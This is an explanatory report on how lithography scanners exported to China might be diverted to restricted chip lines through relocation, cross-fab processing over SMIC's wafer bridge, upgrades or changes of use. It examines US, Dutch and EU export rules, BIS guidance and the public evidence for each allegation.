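# Diversion of lithography tools after export to China: relocated machines, cross-fab wafer processing and unauthorised upgrades

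## How a lawfully exported scanner can end up serving a restricted chip line

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require a company to get a government licence before selling certain machines abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan apply these controls to China, mainly to limit how many advanced chips Chinese firms can make for artificial intelligence and military use. Much of the dispute over these controls is about scanners, the lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Chinese chip factories (fabs) have lawfully bought hundreds of scanners, mostly from the Dutch company ASML.

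Diversion occurs when a scanner lawfully sold to a fab for making ordinary chips later serves an advanced-chip line that the seller could not have supplied directly. This can happen without anything crossing a border, and in some cases without anything moving. Whether it breaks any law depends on what the scanner can do, who made it and which country's rules still apply to it in China.

### What a scanner does

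A chip is a stack of several dozen patterned layers. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. The scanner then shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the pattern, shrinks the image through a lens and repeats it across the wafer. Other machines etch material away or deposit it, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer.

A short formula gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

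smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can bring to the wafer, and k is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot fall below 0.25. In air the numerical aperture stays below 1, so the resolution of a machine using 193 nm deep ultraviolet (DUV) light can be no finer than about 48 nm. Immersion DUV machines put a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, the value on the product page for ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, and lowers the limit to about 36 nm. In practice ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* resolves 38 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and print much finer lines in one pass. The Dutch government agreed in 2019, at Washington's urging, not to let any EUV machines go to China, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, the former US official McGuire's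 2025 testimony to a congressional subcommittee.

A resolution of 38 nm means lines 38 nm wide with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 76 nm. The tightest layers of a 7 nm-class chip repeat roughly every 40 nm or less ("7 nm" is a generation name and doesn't match any dimension on the chip). Fabs can make these layers on immersion machines by multipatterning, which splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and prints each in the gaps of the last. In a common variant, the fab exposes the wafer once, doubles the number of lines by deposition and etching, and then uses further exposures to cut them to length. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* describes the result as workable but expensive, with more steps at which a wafer can go wrong and fewer good chips. Observers widely believe that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker,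 produced its Kirin 9000-class phone processors for Huawei this way.

Multipatterning requires accurate overlay, which is how closely one exposed pattern lines up with an earlier one. If two exposures are meant to leave lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, and the later pattern lands 3 nm off, one gap shrinks to 17 nm and its neighbour grows to 23 nm. An error of 1.4 nm leaves gaps of 18.6 and 21.4 nm. Large errors make wires touch or connections miss, and every added exposure is another chance for such an error. ASML has steadily reduced the error, from 3 nm on the NXT:1950i, which dates from 2010, to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i and 1 nm on the NXT:2050i (Raaijmakers, *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*, 2021).

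Throughput limits how many wafers a line can start, while overlay mostly affects how many of the chips work. A layer that needs three exposures takes three passes through a scanner, so a machine rated at 330 wafers an hour, like the NXT:1980Fi, finishes that layer on only about 110 wafers an hour. A fab that can always buy another scanner can treat this as a cost, but for a fab that can't, the speed of its existing machines limits how many advanced chips it can make. Export rules now cover both throughput and overlay because both affect a line's output of working chips.

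### The layers of control

The US rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Some machines need a licence whoever the Chinese buyer is. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) widened that group, and *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the limits in force as of August 2026. The group includes all scanners with a wavelength below 193 nm, including EUV, and machines at 193 nm or above that can print features of 45 nm or less and have an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. The 45 nm limit restricts the second category to immersion machines, since a 193 nm scanner without water cannot print features smaller than 48 nm.

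The legal measure is "dedicated chuck overlay", the accuracy with which a scanner places a new pattern on one that the same scanner printed. Brochures often quote a different figure. ASML's 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980Fi, for example, is machine-matched overlay, which applies to layers printed by different scanners, so it is a poor guide to which side of a legal line the model falls on.

Between 1.50 and 2.40 nm lies a middle band, and here the Dutch and US texts use the same numbers to different effect.

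| Item | US rules | Dutch and EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner, overlay 1.50 nm or less | Entry 3B001.f.1: licence for all of China | EU entry 3B501.f.1.b: licence for export from any EU country |
| Immersion scanner, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Entry 3B993.f.1: licence for certain Chinese fabs | Dutch entry 3B801.f.6: licence for export from the Netherlands |
| Immersion scanner, overlay above 2.40 nm | General entry 3B991: end-user and end-use controls only | Outside the scanner entries |
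| Add-on that speeds up a scanner in either controlled band | Entry 3B993.f.3: gains of more than 1% | Dutch entry 3B801.f.7: gains of at least 1% |

The next layer of US controls applies to the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exports to them need a licence, which it often refuses. BIS added the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and SMIC in 2020, and in December 2024 it tightened the terms for sixteen fabs it had judged to be making advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that BIS often lists only parts of a firm and some of its subsidiaries, so unlisted affiliates can keep buying.

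An end-use control is meant to cover items that the control list misses. It is in section 744.23 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. A supplier needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even a replacement valve, if it knows that the item will help produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips (for logic, 16/14 nm or below). A supplier that does not know what level of chip a facility makes still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, software and technology. BIS can also notify a company in writing that a particular sale needs a licence. By default, BIS refuses licences for buyers headquartered in China. However, the control depends on what the supplier knew at the time of the export or transfer, and a fab's plans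 can change after that.

All of this applies only to items "subject to" the US regulations, and a scanner built in Veldhoven is not automatically one of them. The US claims jurisdiction over such scanners mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this claim to chipmaking tools that contain even one chip produced with US equipment. McGuire thinks this covers practically every chipmaking tool in the world. But BIS exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, because it wanted their governments to adopt matching controls.

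Exports of ASML's machines are therefore controlled mainly by Dutch rules. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, has required licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion models since 1 September 2023. An amendment a year later, the Staatscourant's *Bijlage behorende bij de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), added the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, which had until then needed US licences for some Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* quotes ASML's explanation, which cites a US provision that stops applying once the exporting country controls the same item. Computable reported that ASML expected no effect on revenue and regarded the change as mainly administrative.

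The current Dutch text is the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), which applies from 15 November 2025. It keeps the middle band on the national list, along with software and technology for using those scanners. The band at 1.50 nm and below moved to the EU's common list, for which the slide deck *EU Export Controls regulatory updates* gives ASML's DUV machines as the example. Listed scanners can still be exported with a licence. The Dutch government decides on applications, and McGuire complained in November 2025 that it still let through immersion machines that China could not make advanced chips without.

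### One model, two fabs

Together, these controls make the legality of a middle-band scanner depend largely on where it will be installed. For example, two fabs might operate in the same industrial district, one making 28 nm chips for cars and appliances and the other making 7 nm processors. If only the 7 nm fab is on the Entity List, the Dutch government can approve an NXT:1980i for the 28 nm fab and refuse the same machine for its neighbour. ASML markets the NXT:1980Fi for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive transistor layers, in both advanced and mature chips.

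The controls are open to this kind of diversion because they try to spare ordinary chipmaking. A control on all sales to China is easier to police, because customs officers only need to recognise the machine. Enforcing a control on particular fabs requires knowing where the machine is and what it is making years after delivery, in a country where US officials have had trouble inspecting even licensed buyers. McGuire argues on these grounds that country-wide controls leave "far fewer opportunities for diversion inside China", and a pending US bill, the MATCH Act, would move towards such controls.

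### How many machines are already there

Smuggling and stockpiling can also enlarge China's fleet of lithography tools, and both are often confused with diversion. Smuggling means bringing a machine into the country without the required licence, so the offence is complete on arrival and the maker never approved a Chinese buyer. Tom's Hardware doubts that anyone could smuggle a 180-ton scanner unnoticed. Stockpiling means lawfully buying machines in quantities that make sense only if the buyer expects the rules to tighten. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS's slow rule-making can signal coming restrictions and so give Chinese firms time to stockpile.

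According to McGuire's figures, China bought 15 to 20 immersion machines a year in 2021 and 2022 and 90 in 2024, when it accounted for 70% of ASML's worldwide sales of these machines. The surge can be explained without diversion, but it put many scanners where they could be diverted.

Estimates of the whole fleet are often repeated but weakly supported. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, puts it at more than 300 machines in October 2026, after purchases of over $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026. It does not name who made the estimate or say whether all the DUV machines it counts are immersion models. Figures as high as 350 also circulate without a traceable author. McGuire's numbers add up to between 120 and 130 immersion machines for 2021, 2022 and 2024 alone, so a total of around 300 is plausible once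 the missing years are included, though it is best treated as an order of magnitude.

### Four pathways

US law treats most of what can happen to these machines next as an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer (in-country)* defines this as a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. Such a transfer is often legal, and it needs a licence only if the item is subject to US rules and the item, the new user or the new use requires one. The rest of this subsection assumes that the item is subject to US rules.

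Relocation means that the scanner goes to a site or owner that its export terms did not cover. For example, a 28 nm fab might sell an immersion scanner to a 7 nm fab across town. A sale between companies changes the end user, so it is clearly an in-country transfer. A move between two fabs of one company is less clear because the end user may be the same legal person, in which case it depends on whether the end use has changed. If the machine moves from one 28 nm line to another under the same owner, neither the end user nor the end use has changed, but the move could still breach a licence that names the site.

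In cross-fab processing, wafers travel to a scanner that stays in its original fab. For example, a restricted fab sends half-finished wafers next door for their immersion exposures and takes them back for the remaining steps. This pathway is the hardest to classify. The owner can argue that it is still the only user of its machine. On a plain reading, however, a scanner that prints layers of 7 nm chips has acquired a new end use, whoever owns it. The classification can also depend on whether two linked buildings, such as SMIC's connected fabs, count as one "facility". If they do, the end-use control applies to both from the start.

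An unauthorised upgrade raises a scanner's performance beyond what export rules allow its maker to provide. For example, a fab might have an outside firm replace parts of an older scanner to improve its overlay. The scanner's user and use can both stay the same, so there may be no in-country transfer of the scanner. Supplying the parts is more likely to be the violation. The US list covers add-ons that improve an immersion machine's resolution and overlay into either controlled band, as well as those that speed up a controlled scanner by more than 1%. The Dutch list has a nearly identical entry on speed. If the parts are Chinese and involve no US technology, US law may not apply to the upgrade. Upgrades are of particular interest for machines like the NXT:1950i, which have an overlay of about 3 nm and so fall outside the controlled bands as sold.

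In a change of use in place, a fab keeps the same scanners, with the same parts, but uses them to make a different product. For example, a fab that bought its scanners for 28 nm chips starts a 7 nm line with them. The US definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use by itself, so this counts as a transfer even though the scanners haven't changed hands, and the end-use control requires a licence for it. The fab is at fault. A supplier that shipped the scanners in good faith years earlier broke no rule by that sale, but once it learns of the new line, it needs a licence to supply the next spare part.

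### When the scanner is Dutch

The assumption behind those answers may not hold for an ASML machine. Suppose a Chinese fab bought an NXT:1980i under a Dutch licence and now wants to pass it to a fab on the Entity List. This would be a transfer under the US definition, but the machine may not be subject to US rules at that moment.

The argument for US jurisdiction is that the scanner still contains chips made with US technology, and that the handover takes place in China, which has no exemption. The argument against it is that BIS created the exemption so that allied governments would regulate their own companies' tools. McGuire describes the exemption as covering foreign-made items from those countries, which could mean that it applies for a machine's whole life. US-made content in a particular machine could give the US a separate basis for jurisdiction. The outcome may therefore differ between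 two scanners of the same model, depending on their parts and on when and how they left the Netherlands.

BIS can get around this problem by punishing the company without changing the status of the machine. In September 2025 it added several Chinese firms to the Entity List after accusing them, according to the Congressional Research Service, of supplying SMIC with controlled equipment. A listing cuts the firm off from later purchases but does not bring back the tools already supplied.

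The Dutch position is weak in another way, because the regulation requires a licence for export, and moving a scanner by lorry between two Chinese fabs is not an export from the Netherlands. The Dutch government can instead rely on the conditions it attached to the export licence. Under the 2023 regulation, it can withdraw a licence if those conditions are breached, but this hurts a fab that already has its machines much less than one waiting for more deliveries. Scanners that were exported before their model required a licence (from September 2023 for the NXT:2000i and September 2024 for the 1970i and 1980i) carried no conditions under this regulation. These probably include some of the 90 machines that China bought in 2024.

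## SMIC's connected fabs and the wafer bridge

When the US end-use control on advanced-chip fabs took effect in October 2022, suppliers needed to know how much of a factory site it covered. A large chipmaker may run several fabs at one address, some making advanced chips and others much older kinds. Within three weeks, BIS said it would treat each building separately. In 2024 a US research firm reported that an automated track connected two SMIC fabs, one restricted and the other allowed to receive most foreign tools.

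### One building, one facility

The control's scope depends on what counts as a "facility". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) applied an existing regulatory definition of a facility as "a building or outdoor area" that people use for a particular purpose. Asked about a campus with 14 nm work in one building and 28 nm work in another, BIS replied that these were two facilities. The control would cover the whole of a building that housed both an advanced and a mature line, but if the lines were in separate buildings, it covered only the advanced one, even if both buildings had the same address and legal owner. In that case, BIS asked suppliers to "exercise sufficient due diligence" to make sure that their goods served the mature building. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) repeated this guidance unchanged.

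This did not make cross-fab processing lawful. BIS had left packaging and testing plants outside the control, reasoning that their work does not change a chip's technology level. But printing a layer of a 7 nm-class chip is part of what makes it 7 nm-class. On a natural reading, a mature fab that printed such layers for its neighbour would itself become a facility where advanced production occurs. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), BIS later explained that a facility can be a place that carries out only late-stage engineering or early-stage manufacturing steps, which supports this reading.

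Unless a supplier had reason to think that advanced wafers were coming in from next door, it could assume that the mature-node building processed only mature-node wafers and sell to it without a licence under the end-use control. The guidance did not identify a physical link between the buildings as such a reason.

### What SemiAnalysis reported

Two years to the day after BIS published that guidance, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis described a case that seemed to fit the gap. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote that a wafer bridge connects two SMIC fabs, with an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. They argued that the two buildings form a continuous cleanroom and are effectively one fab for production, although they were legally separate. One was on the Entity List and made advanced logic for AI chips, while the other could import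 "dual use" tools because it ran only older processes.

They then asked readers, "Do you believe they aren't sharing anything over the wafer bridge?" The accusation rests on that question. In their account of the bridge, they don't name either fab, say when the bridge was built, give a number of wafers, or cite anyone who saw restricted wafers cross.

The pictures cannot fill these gaps. Patel and colleagues credit the picture accompanying the bridge passage to SemiAnalysis itself, and those of two other sites to SkyWatch, a satellite-imagery company. An image taken from above can show that a covered link runs between two buildings, but not whether there is a track inside, which way the carriers travel or what is in them.

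A week later, in a letter to the head of BIS, McCaul (2024), then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, identified the restricted side as SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line. He complained that BIS could refuse a tool for SMIC South and then approve the same tool for the fab at the other end of the bridge. His source for the bridge was the SemiAnalysis article.

The two accounts differ on the status of the second fab. Patel and colleagues describe it as free to import, whereas McCaul wrote of BIS approving licences for it. This matters because BIS can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, but cannot do either when a sale needs no licence. If McCaul is right, BIS's own decisions were part of the problem, and BIS could have dealt with it without a new rule. McCaul did not name the second fab, which would have settled the point.

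### How two fabs can share a scanner

None of these sources documents cross-fab processing at SMIC step by step, but any two connected fabs would have to do it in roughly the same way. Modern fabs keep wafers in sealed plastic carriers, usually 25 to a carrier, and small vehicles on ceiling rails take the carriers from machine to machine. A wafer bridge extends the rails into the next building. Suppose that the restricted fab is short of immersion scanners and borrows one for a single layer:

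1. The restricted fab prepares the wafers, depositing the material that the new layer will shape, and loads them into a sealed carrier.
2. The carrier crosses the bridge to a scanner in the mature fab. The mask for that layer has to be there too.
3. A machine attached to the scanner coats each wafer with its light-sensitive film before the exposure and develops the pattern afterwards. These steps stay together because the exposed film deteriorates if it has to wait.
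4. The mature fab measures how well the pattern lines up with the layers below, and the carrier goes back.
5. The restricted fab etches the pattern into the material, strips off the film and prepares the wafers for the next exposure.

With multipatterning, the wafers may make this trip two or three times before one layer is complete. Between visits, the scanner can keep printing 28 nm chips. Patel and colleagues argue that the same method works for any advanced tool in the mature fab, including American etching and deposition machines.

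### What makes sharing difficult

A bridge solves only the transport problem. The hardest remaining problem is probably overlay, because every machine has its own slight distortions. The NXT:1980Fi has a machine-matched overlay of 2.5 nm, so two exposures meant to leave 20 nm gaps could leave gaps of 17.5 and 22.5 nm.

Fabs can reduce this error in two ways. They can run all the exposures that must line up most closely on one scanner, which in a shared arrangement means sending wafers next door for a whole group of steps. They can also measure the mismatch and correct for it. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two kinds of measuring equipment to its control list, one that records the shape of a wafer before exposure and one that checks focus and overlay after development, citing the importance of overlay for multipatterning.

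Processing wafers on a borrowed machine can contaminate both those wafers and the ones the mature fab makes for its own customers. A sealed carrier protects wafers in transit but not inside the machine. A 28 nm line may tolerate particles that would spoil a 7 nm chip, and a metal used freely in one process can ruin transistors made in another.

Delay is another problem. Some steps have to follow each other within hours because fresh surfaces oxidise or absorb moisture from the air. Wafers also have to queue for a borrowed scanner, and staff at the mature fab have to decide whose go first.

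Finally, the two fabs have to share information. Each fab runs software that tracks every batch of wafers, selects the recipe for the next step and assigns the batch to a machine. Either one system has to control both buildings or the two systems have to exchange this data, including the alignment measurements from earlier layers. Cross-fab processing on any useful scale would leave a detailed record of which wafers crossed and what was done to them. SMIC would hold that record, which would be far better evidence than a photograph of the bridge.

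### How much one scanner could add

A rough calculation shows why borrowed scanner time would be worth this trouble. Assume that an immersion scanner processes 250 wafers an hour and is available for 75% of a 30-day month:

250 × 24 × 30 × 0.75 = 135,000 exposures a month

If an advanced wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, that is enough for 135,000 ÷ 40 = 3,375 wafers, or about 3,400.

All three inputs are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from SMIC. The hourly rate is lower than the 330 that ASML quotes for the NXT:1980Fi because few machines reach their rated speed in daily production. The number of exposures depends on the chip and on how the fab splits up its densest layers. The table keeps availability at 75% and varies the other two inputs.

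| Immersion exposures per wafer | Advanced wafers a month at 250 an hour | Advanced wafers a month at 330 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,500 | 5,940 |
| 40 | 3,375 | 4,455 |
| 50 | 2,700 | 3,564 |

Across this range, one scanner supports between 2,700 and 6,000 advanced wafers a month. The mature fab could provide as many exposures as one full-time scanner by using a tenth of the time on each of ten scanners, all of which would still be used mostly for the chips they were bought to make.

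McCaul repeated an estimate by industry experts that SMIC might soon make more than one million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. If each wafer yielded 25 working dies (again an assumption), 3,375 wafers a month would produce about a million dies a year. The number of finished processors would be lower if some used two dies each.

This is the most that one borrowed scanner could add. The wafers still need etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, so a restricted fab that is also short of machines for those steps gains little from extra exposures. But a fab short only of immersion scanners could gain a great deal from using a few in the fab next door.

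### A bridge compared with a lorry

A fab without a bridge could send its wafers by road, but whether that is practical depends on how often they have to travel. If each exposure required a separate trip, the 135,000 monthly exposures in the example would require 5,400 round trips by 25-wafer carriers, or 180 a day. An overhead track can easily handle this, since a busy fab moves carriers far more often than that within one building.

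A lorry can take dozens of carriers at once, so the number of journeys would be manageable too. But transport by lorry would delay each wafer, because staff have to pack the carriers against dust and shock, wait for a full load, drive it to the other fab and clean the packaging before it enters the cleanroom. If this added four hours to a round trip, 40 trips would add 160 hours, or almost a week, to the production of every wafer. If a bridge added half an hour, the total would be 20 hours. Both delays are guesses, but the actual difference is likely to be large.

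Road transport therefore suits a fab that sends wafers away for a few long blocks of work. This would not be unusual, since chipmakers already ship wafers between sites for packaging and testing. A bridge lets two buildings operate as one fab, because it makes it practical to send a wafer next door for a single step and bring it back within the same hour. Closing bridges would make cross-fab processing slower and more awkward, but it would still be possible.

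### The connected-buildings red flag

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position on 2 December 2024, five weeks after the SemiAnalysis article, by adding a red flag to its guidance for exporters. Under *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, a supplier that sees no red flags may rely on what its customer tells it. If it sees one, it must ask questions, and if it ships without a satisfactory explanation, it risks being treated as having had "knowledge" of a violation. It also may not deliberately avoid learning the facts, which BIS calls self-blinding.

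Red Flag 27 applies where the buyer's building is physically connected to one that produces advanced-node chips. In the US Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a mature fab with "a bridge, tunnel, or other connection" to an advanced one. Unless BIS resolves the matter in an advisory opinion, "the two buildings are treated as a single 'facility'" under the end-use control. A supplier then needs a licence to send the mature fab any item under US jurisdiction, on the same terms as for the advanced fab.

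This reverses the burden of the 2022 guidance, which let the supplier treat the mature building as separate unless something suggested otherwise. The connection itself is now a warning sign that only BIS can clear. It is also unusually easy to notice, because equipment makers send engineers into the cleanroom to install their tools, where they can see an overhead track running through the wall. Under BIS's guidance, what an employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

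An advisory opinion has to confirm that the chips the building produces fall below the advanced level. The text does not require BIS to check whether wafers arrive from the building next door for a few steps. A fab with a real 28 nm business could describe that business accurately and not mention those wafers. If BIS relied on the description, it could clear the arrangement that the red flag was meant to catch, though it is free to ask about shared processing before it answers. According to Morgan Lewis, such opinions are not strictly binding but reflect BIS's official position.

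The red flag's legal basis is also weak. It appears in a supplement that BIS says "does not change or interpret" the regulations, which still define a facility as a building. A company facing a penalty could argue that guidance cannot treat two buildings as one facility. BIS could reply that it is punishing the company for ignoring a warning, however "facility" is defined. That reply would be much stronger if BIS could also show that advanced wafers had passed through the second building.

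The red flag is limited in three other ways. BIS has exempted fabs with its strictest Entity List designation from this part of the end-use control, because their listing already requires a licence, so the red flag matters mainly for neighbouring fabs without that designation. A separate rule restricts US persons from servicing foreign-made tools at advanced fabs, but the red flag's treatment of connected fabs as a single facility does not apply to that rule. Most importantly, the red flag covers only items under US jurisdiction. The immersion scanners that would make cross-fab processing most valuable come from the Netherlands, which makes its own licensing decisions, and Patel and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Dutch and Japanese governments had not adopted the US end-use controls. The red flag can therefore stop an American etching machine from reaching the mature fab, but the Dutch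 government could still approve a scanner for the same building.

### Why Moolenaar called it a loophole

Representative John Moolenaar, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), criticised the new rule two days after it took effect. In a letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024), he accused BIS of creating a loophole that let US companies keep shipping advanced technology to blacklisted fabs connected by bridge or tunnel to unlisted ones. He wrote that SMIC "could easily" use such a link to move sensitive US technology between its buildings, and that BIS needed stronger restrictions on neighbouring fabs.

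Moolenaar's claim that the red flag made matters worse is hard to sustain against the 2022 guidance, because the red flag closed most of a gap that had been open for two years. He did not explain how it made matters worse, and it directly addresses the danger he described. His complaint makes more sense as a comparison with a flat ban. A ban would stop a connected fab from getting any advanced tools, whereas under the red flag an advisory opinion could still allow some sales.

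Moolenaar also objected to the same rule's new Restricted Fabrication Facility exception, which lets certain listed fabs that are not making advanced chips buy older equipment without a licence. BIS initially made it available to one entity. The supplier has to notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the equipment is not making advanced-node chips. If it learns that the use has changed, it must tell BIS within one business day. The weakness of the exception is that it relies on suppliers to report what happens in factories they do not run. It does not override the end-use control, so a supplier could not use it for a fab that counts as advanced because of a wafer bridge.

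Another objection was to the different terms BIS had set for different SMIC sites. SMIC's Beijing operation faced a presumption of denial, while its Shanghai operation had a carve-out for equipment designed for 200 mm wafers. Shilov pointed out in *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*, a report for Tom's Hardware, that this carve-out is narrow. Some tools can handle both 200 and 300 mm wafers, but the most critical ones work only with 300 mm wafers, and suppliers could no longer ship those to SMIC's older Shanghai fab. ASML's current immersion scanners are 300 mm machines, so the carve-out would not help SMIC get one.

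### Hard cases

Some situations fall outside the red flag or only partly inside it.

Two unconnected fabs on opposite sides of a street remain separate facilities, even if lorries carry wafers between them every day. SemiAnalysis saw the same risk in unlisted companies, some linked to Huawei, that build beside restricted fabs. The supplier still has to carry out the due diligence that BIS asked for in 2022, and other red flags may apply. One covers a mature fab that orders equipment designed for advanced chips, which it should not need. But an order for a machine useful at both 28 nm and 7 nm would not raise this flag.

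BIS's wording leaves it unclear whether a connection that carries only people or pipes counts as a red flag. The introduction to the rule describes buildings connected so that chip production can take place across them, which would leave out an office walkway, but the red flag itself refers to any "other connection". A cautious supplier would follow the broader wording and ask BIS. The introduction also suggests that an exporter could demonstrate for itself that the second fab is not making advanced chips, whereas the red flag requires an advisory opinion.

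**Removing the bridge.** The red flag is worded in the present tense, so it would not literally cover an order that SMIC placed after taking down a bridge between the buildings. A supplier that knew about the old bridge would still have reason to ask why it was removed and how wafers now moved, because BIS's list of warning signs gives only examples. Removing a bridge just before an inspection would not undo an earlier violation. If restricted wafers had crossed, the mature fab had already taken part in advanced production. But the violation would be harder to prove, because US officials have limited means of checking sites inside China. They would find two separate buildings and would need the fabs' production records to learn more.

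If the bridge is built after a machine is delivered, the original sale stays lawful, as it does when a fab later changes its product. But once the supplier learns of the bridge, it has to treat any further machine or spare part as going to an advanced facility.

The red flag took effect on 2 December 2024 and did not require any fab to remove or switch off equipment, so a mature fab that had filled its cleanroom before then kept all its tools. This is the red flag's biggest weakness as a remedy, because Chinese fabs bought so many machines between 2022 and 2024.

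The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still affect the later use of such tools through the servicing, upgrades and software keys that their makers supply. Under Red Flag 22, suppliers should be wary of requests to service or upgrade a machine if they are unsure whether it reached its present owner with the right licence. The same rule also covers software keys, the codes that let a customer run a machine or its software for a set period. If a licence requirement appears after the original sale, the supplier needs a licence to issue the next key. A tool that depends on regular renewals could therefore stop working as its maker intended, while one with a permanent key would be unaffected. For Dutch scanners, this again depends on whether the software, parts or service fall under US jurisdiction.

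### Whether restricted wafers crossed

The SemiAnalysis article, the two congressional letters and the December 2024 rule do not show a restricted wafer crossing the bridge. The letters are not independent evidence of the bridge, because McCaul and Moolenaar both cited the SemiAnalysis article for it and added no observation of their own. BIS did not name SMIC when it explained the red flag, so the rule confirms that the agency took the risk from connected fabs seriously, but not that it had found wafers moving between these two.

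A company can have ordinary reasons to connect its fabs, such as sharing measuring equipment, balancing work between busy and idle machines, or moving a product to a newer building without interrupting production. The date of SMIC's bridge would be useful evidence about intent, because if SMIC built it before the end-use control existed, it can hardly have designed it to exploit BIS's definition of a building. However, a bridge built for innocent reasons in 2019 could still have carried restricted wafers in 2024.

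McCaul instead argued from what SMIC South produced, calling the fab's progress "a smoking gun". Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC in August 2023, and the fab's output appeared to be improving. He reasoned that SMIC South would have lacked the US tools and parts it needed if companies had followed their licences strictly.

The output shows that SMIC had the necessary equipment but not how SMIC got it, because lawful purchases, relocated tools and cross-fab processing would all lead to the same chips. McCaul himself suggested that BIS had probably approved enough licences for the company to stockpile what it needed, which would be a policy failure but not necessarily a violation. The phone went on sale days before the Netherlands began to require licences for the NXT:2000i and later scanners, so SMIC could have bought the machines used to make its processor without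 breaking Dutch rules.

Comparing SMIC South's output with its scanner capacity could provide evidence of cross-fab processing. On the assumptions used above, each immersion scanner there supports about 3,400 advanced wafers a month. If the fab produced well beyond what its own scanners could handle, the extra exposures must have been done elsewhere, and the building at the other end of the bridge would be the first place to check. The comparison requires reliable figures for both the fab's scanners and its monthly wafer output, and neither McCaul nor SemiAnalysis provided them.

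Neither the SemiAnalysis passage on the bridge nor Shilov's report on the Moolenaar letter includes a response from SMIC. Patel and colleagues refer to "flimsy public compliance statements" that give legal cover while fabs keep installing tools, but they don't link any particular statement to the bridge. We can infer little from the lack of a denial, since companies often don't comment on allegations of this kind.

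Suppliers have responded to the December 2024 rule in general terms. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents around 270 American companies, did not discuss connected buildings in its comment to BIS, but reported that 75% of respondents to its member survey named due diligence as a main difficulty in complying with export controls. It also asked BIS to abolish its limits on servicing in China, because no allied country had imposed similar ones and foreign competitors were taking the business. The council warned that broad controls were causing American firms to lose visibility into the Chinese market. That argument has some force here, because a supplier whose engineers no longer enter a fab is less likely to notice a track leading to the building next door.

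Later US action against SMIC's suppliers has concerned equipment. Reuters' *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East* (2025) names two of the SMIC suppliers that BIS listed that September, GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology. They had acquired American tools for SMIC's operations in Beijing, whereas SMIC South is in Shanghai. The 2026 penalty against Applied Materials also concerned machines shipped to SMIC. Both cases make it more plausible that SMIC would use any route open to it, but neither involved wafers moving between fabs.

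## Huawei-linked companies that buy tools next door to restricted fabs

A restricted chipmaker that has no wafer bridge to a better-equipped fab might still get relocated tools if a friendly company that is free to import them buys them and passes them on. The main allegation of this kind concerns Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that has been on the Entity List since 2019 (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Huawei designs its own phone and AI processors but has relied on other companies to make them. Since about 2022, young Chinese companies that US legislators, journalists and analysts link to Huawei have been building fabs. Several of them could buy American equipment freely while a fab across the street could not. The evidence that these companies are connected is fairly good, but no public account identifies a tool that moved from one to another.

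### Who owns the companies

Most of the network is in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, and much of it has the same owner. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (House Select Committee on the CCP, October 2025) uses Chinese corporate filings to trace PXW, SwaySure, Pengxinxu (which it calls PST) and the toolmaker SiCarrier to the Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, an arm of the city government. The committee's two leaders had already linked the first three companies to the group in a letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024), but some of their sources were posts on Chinese forums and a question-and-answer site.

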